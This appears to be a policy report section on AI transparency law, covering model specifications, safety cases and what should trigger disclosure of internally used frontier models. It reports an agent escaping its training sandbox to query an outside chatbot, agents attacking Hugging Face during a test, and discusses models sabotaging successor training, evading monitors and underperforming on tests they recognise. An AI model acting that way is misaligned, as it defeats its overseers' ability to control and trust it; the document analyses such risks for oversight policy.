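On September 16, a coalition that included Encode, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding safety standards. It wanted the government to write the standards, independent auditors to check companies, and models to be examined before they are deployed "both internally and externally".

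The coalition accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and OpenAI had by then acknowledged one episode that it had not disclosed. A lack of transparency is mainly a reason to make disclosure mandatory and have someone verify it. The case for standards is that a company can truthfully report an unacceptable danger and carry on. Jacobs made a similar point when she said that Americans' safety should not depend "on a company's promise".

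Defenders of disclosure answer that nobody yet knows how to write good standards. Bailey and the Carnegie report had both warned against setting fixed rules too early, and Ball expected officials to design them badly. Officials could also misuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company the president dislikes. The power could also backfire if Congress wrote it poorly. Hashim wrote that Anthropic's October draft would arguably have made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

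Blocking powers may also make companies less candid. If a frank report could lead the government to shut down a company's most valuable research project, its lawyers will want to describe the risks as mildly as the facts allow, and its managers may prefer not to run some tests. Government evaluators inside the company would reduce this problem because they could run the tests themselves. Private assessors could also help, although the company hires them.

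The argument for disclosure alone is much stronger for released models than for internal ones, because outsiders can test a released model and complain about what they find. Under the state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the detailed information about internal use goes to a few officials in confidence. Those officials can't rally public opinion with a secret summary, so if they also lack the power to act, a worrying report may change nothing. Congress could give them that power, make more of the information public, or both. Publishing company-wide totals on automated research would not require anyone to agree on safety standards first, and could begin long before a federal testing program was ready.

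## Publishing model specifications and safety cases

Companies could also publish model specifications (how they want their models to behave) and safety cases (why a particular use is safe enough) without waiting for agreed safety standards. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024 that the public should see both. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish specifications voluntarily, but outsiders often can't tell whether these apply to models that only staff use.

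### What OpenAI's Model Spec contains

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes and uses its specification, which it first published in 2024. The specification's core is a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, and neither the developers who build on a model nor its users can override them. Other rules are defaults, which people can change. For example, a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. It should avoid abuse by default, but generally agree to mock a user who asks to be mocked.

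Short examples show how to apply the rules. In one, someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking them to justify it ethically.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behavior the company wants and leaves out most of how the company produces that behavior. A company can therefore publish a detailed specification without giving rivals its training methods.

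On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in substance. Some additions matter for internal use. Under them, a model should support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should flag evidence that it or its oversight has gone wrong. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the task. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a training run or a test, unless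 someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This last rule is relevant to an incident three months earlier, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test.

### Why publish a specification

Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons for publishing model specifications in their Time article. A published specification lets users tell whether a strange behavior is intended, and lets researchers collect and study the unintended cases. Publication also makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem in the document and get it fixed, much as publishing software code tends to make it more secure. Most importantly, they thought people had a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles companies train powerful systems to follow, once those systems are part of the economy and government.

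Mowshowitz's review is a good example of outside scrutiny. He noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though he said this may change little in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

Internal use weakens the first reason, because outsiders never see how an internal model behaves and so can't compare its behavior with the specification, though employees still can. The democratic argument applies at least as strongly to internal models, because they may train the systems everyone else will later use.

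### Hidden loyalties

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo feared that a company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them. Such a model might behave normally for most employees but help a few executives gain power. The essay also lists less dramatic questions that a handful of people might settle in private. One is whether the strongest models should always be honest, or lie when their makers think it serves the greater good. Another is whether a model whose makers become corrupt should disobey them and alert the public.

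Executives planning a takeover would not publish that goal, so a law requiring an accurate specification for every important internal model would force them to keep a secret set of training goals alongside the public one. Employees who worked on training or testing might notice the difference and would have a clear violation to report. This is much better than relying on employees to decide for themselves what counts as a serious danger.

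The chain of command offers less protection inside a company than outside. When a business builds a product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI, the business and the user are usually different parties, and each has limited authority. Inside OpenAI, the same few people could fill all three roles. They could not override the highest rules by instructing a model that follows the Spec, but they might be able to change the Spec or train a model without it.

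### Which models the published documents cover

OpenAI says its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, without limiting this to released models. However, it refers to "production models" when it discusses compliance. Some internal models probably depart from the Spec by design. For example, researchers' "helpful-only" models cannot follow rules about what to refuse.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz notes relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version that covers only its mainline, general-access Claude models, and acknowledged that some specialized models did not fully fit it. An unreleased model like Model 2 could therefore fall outside it. IFP considers both companies' documents relevant to how models behave when they do AI research, which is a good reason to settle whether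 the documents apply to that work.

Google has published guidelines on what its Gemini app should avoid producing, and Meta has published usage policies that list what customers may not do with its Llama models. In May 2025, xAI began posting the system prompts for its Grok chatbot, which are standing instructions that the company gives the model before a conversation starts. System prompts show what a company tells a finished model, but not what it trained the model to value. All of this material concerns products, so it reveals very little about models that companies keep internal.

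### How a safety case works

A specification sets out how a company wants its model to behave, and the company can use a safety case to argue that it has achieved this. Ball and Kokotajlo would let a developer argue either that its model will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles or, more modestly, that it won't cause a catastrophe. Either way, the developer states a claim, sets out the argument for it and supports each step with evidence.

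Suppose a company wants a model to write research code for its staff. The company claims that three months of this work will not let the model sabotage the training of its successor. It argues that the model shows no tendency towards sabotage, that it cannot change training code without review, and that the reviewers would catch any attempt.

The evidence of the model's good intentions comes from alignment tests and records of its earlier work. To test the limits on its access, security staff try to slip unreviewed code into a training run and fail. To measure detection, they hide 200 harmful changes among ordinary ones. An automated monitor finds 190, and the engineers who read the code find five more, which leaves five, or 2.5 percent, undetected.

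Whether catching 97.5 percent of sabotage attempts is good enough depends on what the company does after it catches the model. If it shuts the model down immediately, sabotage succeeds only if the first attempt goes undetected, which has a 2.5 percent chance. If it repairs the code and keeps using the model, and the model makes 40 attempts, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A safety case should therefore state how the company would respond to detected sabotage, as well as the detection rate.

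These figures also depend on the assumption that the hidden changes resemble the ones the model would make. A model that programs better than the testers might write subtler sabotage, and one that recognizes tests might behave well until they end. This assumption is the weakest part of the case, and repeating the same trial would not fix it.

### What a redacted version could show

The company would have good reason to withhold how its network is arranged, how its monitor works and which kinds of sabotage the monitor missed. The public could still read the claim, the steps of the argument, the overall detection rate, the rule for shutting the model down and the assumption about the hidden changes. An outside expert could use these to calculate the 64 percent figure and ask why the company had not adopted a stricter rule.

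If the company also redacted the detection rate, or described its response only as "appropriate", readers would have little left to criticize. A law could therefore list what a company may not redact, with claims, assumptions and overall results as a sensible minimum.

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public and scientists to evaluate safety cases and offer feedback, rather than have regulators approve them. Kokotajlo later estimated that the measures in his 2025 essay would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but he acknowledged that the same small group would still make the decisions.

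### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." The company admitted that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

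OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models eight days earlier, after an incident described in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent training on search tasks had found a flaw in how the training environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

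A safety case for that training run might have claimed that the agent could not reach the internet, that OpenAI would notice if it did, and that staff would stop it promptly. Only the claim about noticing held up well. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give that order.

In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, each review assesses the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

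The reviews consider different dangers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing such use, the company tests whether the model evades safety restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would behave. Models undergo further tests for release, and outsiders run some of these tests on the most capable models.

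OpenAI plans to publish test results in a system card when it releases a model. 日本時事新聞 describes no comparable public report when a model moves to staff use, so a model could pass the review for staff use and do research for months without the public seeing the safety case. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can nominate an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements.

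These disclosures are useful, but they reveal failures after the fact. Readers would learn more from them if they knew what the company had claimed earlier. The outside organizations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments could provide another view. OpenAI included publication in the pilot's protocols, though an assessor's findings would not replace the company's own argument.

The reviews are also largely voluntary. OpenAI's framework for showing compliance with the law applies the company's risk processes to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. If OpenAI skipped a review before staff used a model, it might therefore have broken a promise without violating this framework.

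Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Anthropic's risk reports make a similar argument about all its models together, and most of that argument is public.

### Who would require either document

The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require model specifications or safety cases. Companies could draw on a safety case when writing the summaries of internal risk they send to state officials, but they can write the summaries without one. IFP reviewed federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act, in August 2026. It concluded that Congress would need to pass new legislation to require specifications, and recommended that Congress do so.

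Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how they intend a model to operate and a detailed justification for accepting its risks. Both go in a report due when the model reaches the market, so a developer may never have to file one for a model it uses only internally. The public does not automatically see the report.

Among the earlier proposals, only Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 article and Kokotajlo's 2025 essay call for publishing safety cases for internal models. Apollo Research would share them with the government at most, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule on specifications covers only public models.

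### Arguments about a mandate

Publishing a specification does not make a model follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short. Training can lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently elsewhere. After the October update, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

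A standard is useful even when models fail to meet it, because people can use it to identify failures. OpenAI has published a set of tests that covers as much of its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. One AI model grades another's answers, using notes that help it judge compliance. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models. Outsiders can run such tests on released models but not on internal ones, so a mandate could require companies to publish results for both. Because the test questions are short, the results would still reveal little about how a model behaves over days of unsupervised research.

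The science behind safety cases is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo, who wants companies to publish them, compared AI unfavorably with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood laws of physics, and its new rockets still explode. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards. A long document full of test results might therefore give readers more confidence in a model's safety than the evidence supports.

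That is a strong argument against letting a safety case serve as a license, but a weaker one against publishing it, since the company will act on its reasoning anyway and outsiders may find mistakes in it. The company also already has much of the evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The public should also know if a company can't explain why it believes a model is safe enough to write its successor's training code.

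A legal duty could also make the documents worse. The Spec is detailed partly because OpenAI writes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. If OpenAI faced a fine whenever a model missed the target, its lawyers would probably want a shorter and vaguer document. Few people would object to the five values in the new Spec, but Mowshowitz points out that they often conflict. A company could comply with a badly written law by publishing a list of such values without explaining how a model should choose between them.

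Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies to answer specific questions, such as whose instructions take priority, which rules nobody can override, and what a model should do if its instructions conflict with the law. Companies would also state which internal models they trained on the published document and how the others differ. Penalties could apply to false statements about what a company trained a model to do, but not to every case in which the model behaved differently.

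## What starts the duty to disclose: release, capability or the calendar

A law that requires specifications, safety cases or figures on automation also needs a trigger for disclosure. The trigger can be the release of a model, a capability the model reaches, a fixed date, or a material change in a company's models or practices. Outsiders can tell when a model is released or a date arrives, but usually only the developer knows about a test result or a change in how its staff work.

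### Disputes over what counts as a release

When a developer releases a model to outsiders, customers and journalists notice, so they can tell when a report is late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to give limited access, collect feedback and improve the model, and would publish a card at the production launch. But according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

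Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added the results of specific tests and concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google later confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public releases. In 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that some people read the White House promise as leaving the timing open, but objected that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all. Google denied breaking its commitments.

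In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of doing so. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have settled the dispute over Gemini, but in a law it would exclude internal use and probably also a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

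The disagreement over OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was instead about which models need a report. OpenAI launched the model on April 14, 2025, without a system card, and a spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. The release date was not entirely clear either. The programmer Simon Willison noted that people had been using GPT-4.1 under the codename Quasar for two weeks before the launch, on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Some safety results came out when the model reached ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it did worse than o3 on one test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

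California's SB 53 rules out OpenAI's excuse because it covers models based on the computing used to train them, not on how they compare with the company's other models. It only partly rules out Google's. With hundreds of millions of users, Google could hardly have claimed the law's exception for development and evaluation, but a company that previews a model under a codename for two weeks might be able to.

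If release triggers the duty to disclose, a company can avoid disclosure by keeping its model internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Four expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep the full model internal and sell cheaper models trained from it. The public would then get system cards for the cheaper models but no information about the model that does the research.

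### Capabilities that only the developer measures

A capability trigger requires someone to run a test and accept the result, and the developer's own staff usually do both. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its internal Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model had reached the "High" threshold in any of three categories, including AI self-improvement. Outsiders may struggle to check such a decision even when the company publishes its tests. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether an earlier model, o1-preview, met the company's definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

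A company can also set a high threshold, or delay the trigger by testing rarely. If it tests every 90 days, and better software tools give a model a dangerous ability the day after a test, nobody will measure that ability for another 89 days. If such gains come at random times, the average delay is 45 days. The company has broken no rule unless the law or its own framework sets a shorter interval.

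A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it, and the company would then have no result to report. Staff might still see the model do excellent work on real research tasks. A better rule would therefore count performance in ordinary use as evidence that a model has reached a threshold.

Short tests can miss problems even if the model does not realize it is being tested. Mythos Preview showed its most concerning behavior only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic found long tasks on networked computers hard to reproduce in a test.

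Despite these problems, a capability trigger can give more warning than a release trigger. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves disclosure closer to when a company notices a new capability, so that people have more time to prepare.

### Fixed dates and material changes

A fixed reporting date is well suited to unannounced models, provided the law also specifies which models the report must cover. Officials can tell that a quarterly report is late even if they have never heard of the models it should include. The main weakness is that a company can use and retire a research model between reports.

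A company can drop a reporting schedule that it set for itself. In the April 2025 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised reports on dangerous-capability tests "at regular cadences", including one soon. In the May 9 version, Google removed that promise from the introduction, although it had added some of the test results.

A duty to report material changes can cover the time between scheduled reports, but someone inside the company has to notice a change and judge it important. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that SB 53 does not define a "material modification" of a safety framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change to a model is big enough to require a new report, so developers partly define what triggers their duty to disclose.

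Gradual automation may not look material in any one week, but if the share of research computing that agents control rises by two percentage points a week, it rises by 26 points over a 13-week quarter. To catch this, a regulator could have companies compare each week with their last filing. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting every new kind of privileged work, which is also easier to apply than a general test of materiality.

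### Disclosure before and during training

All of these triggers usually apply to a model that already exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed starting earlier. Sixteen companies had promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to assess risks across a model's life, including before and during training as appropriate. They had also promised to be open about how they did this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, listed what they could share before a major training run:

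- when they expect training to begin and end, and how much computing it will use
- what is in the training data, such as biological sequences
- how capable they expect the model to be, whether it will approach a risk threshold, and how they will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how they will secure it
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

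Testers who know when training will end can have staff ready. Outsiders can also check the answers against one another, because the amounts of computing and data roughly predict a model's capability. They would have reason to question a company that reports an enormous training run but expects only a modest model. After training, they could compare the testing a company promised with the testing it did. If Google had named its testers in advance, the public might have learned of the British institute's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro well before August.

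Belfield expected the burden to be small because companies already have this information. Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, since rivals could use the dates and computing figures to estimate a product's cost and release date. Security details could help thieves. Belfield suggested that a company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and give the details to its home government. He set out the benefits and drawbacks of publishing dates, computing figures and expected capability, without deciding whether companies should publish them.

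President Biden's executive order required some reporting of this kind until President Trump revoked it. A new duty would give officials earlier notice than any other trigger. But a forecast made before training can be wrong, and Belfield's list does not cover what staff do with the finished model. A company that keeps training an existing model could also dispute when a new run begins.

### One model under six sets of rules

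Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0. On day 14, tests show that it is the developer's first model to cross the company's threshold for automated research, and staff begin using it to build its successor. The developer releases the model to the general public on day 200, or never releases it.

The table assumes that all the rules are in force and cover this company, and that the last periodic reports went out on day 0. The next quarterly reports are therefore due on day 91 and the next six-monthly reports on day 182. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on interpretation or the developer's judgment.

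| Rules | First information, and who receives it | When the public learns, with release on day 200 | When the public learns, without release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Day 14*, the public | Day 14* | Day 14* |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Day 14* or day 200, the public | Day 14* or day 200 | Day 14* or never |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Day 182* or day 200, the public | Day 182* or day 200 | Day 182* or never |
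| SB 53 | Day 91*, California's Office of Emergency Services | Day 200 | Never |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No set date*, CAISI | About day 200* | Never |
| ARI, 2026 | Day 18 or 20*, the federal regulator | By day 200 | Uncertain* |

Ball and Kokotajlo set no deadline for the announcement, so day 14 applies only if the company makes it immediately. The company might remain anonymous. Day 14 applies to Anthropic's 2025 rules only if "deployment" includes use by staff.

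Under Anthropic's 2026 rules, the risk report on day 182 must cover the model only if it is substantially riskier than the models the company offers to outsiders. If the company decides it isn't, the public first learns of the model from a system card on day 200, if at all. An independent evaluator with access to the company's most capable models could learn of it sooner, but Anthropic did not set a date for that access.

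California's officials would receive a summary covering the model by day 91 only if the company had assessed the catastrophic risk from using it internally and kept to the usual quarterly schedule. Even then, the summary might discuss the company's internal models together without identifying this one.

OpenAI set no schedule for its technical assessments. They also depend on measures and assessors that Khan (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) had found missing. If the company planned a release, CAISI would see the model in time to evaluate it before day 200, but OpenAI gave no date for publishing the findings.

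ARI's deadline of four business days would fall on day 18 if day 14 is a Monday, and on day 20 if it is any other weekday. If the company did not consider the change material, the government would wait for the quarterly filing on day 91. That filing would measure automation across the company and might not describe the model separately. ARI also wants each developer's safety framework to state when the developer will notify federal authorities about each kind of risk, so the company's framework might require a notice on day 14. ARI would also have developers publish regular risk reports, but it did not specify how often, or whether the reports must describe unreleased models.

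The order changes if the company tests late. Suppose staff start using the model on day 14, but nobody tests its research ability until day 150. Ball and Kokotajlo's announcement would then come more than four months after staff started using the model. ARI's filing could still be due in the third week, because it depends on how far the company has automated its research, not on a test score.

### What a release trigger does well

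If the duty to disclose starts at release, courts can usually establish the date from public facts, once the law has defined release. Developers already test and document the models they sell, so reporting on them adds little work. Developers also train many experimental versions that they soon abandon, and with a release trigger, officials don't receive a report on each one. Most usefully, outsiders can compare a report on a released model with the model itself.

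A release trigger also reveals less to rivals, who can try the model on the day the report comes out. In the timeline, rivals would learn from an announcement on day 14 that automated research at this level was possible, 186 days before the release. Thieves could also learn that there was a model worth stealing, even if they did not know which company had it. METR compared disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing newly discovered software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately.

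These are good reasons to publish detailed system cards at release, but they don't justify keeping officials uninformed for the 186 days before release. A company could tell the government in confidence on day 14 and publish later. This would protect most of its secrets, though the public would still have to wait.

### Why some proposals combine triggers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework ties system cards to model releases and risk reports to fixed dates, and the company already publishes both. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The card refers readers to the August 2026 risk report, which attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. System cards describe particular models in detail, and periodic risk reports can cover problems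 and models that no release would reveal.

ARI's blueprint combines all four triggers. Developers would publish test results at release, file figures on automation every quarter, report material changes within days, and notify the government when capabilities reach thresholds set in the developers' own frameworks. A company that delayed a test or overlooked a gradual change would still have to file every quarter. But a company may have to report the same facts several times under slightly different definitions.

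The start of wide internal use could also trigger disclosure. Companies already treat it as a distinct step, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment of its Astra model. A law could require a company to send officials a short notice when wide internal use begins, and a fuller report on the next fixed date to cover problems that emerge only in use. In the timeline, officials would receive the notice on day 14 and the report on day 91, even if the company never released the model.
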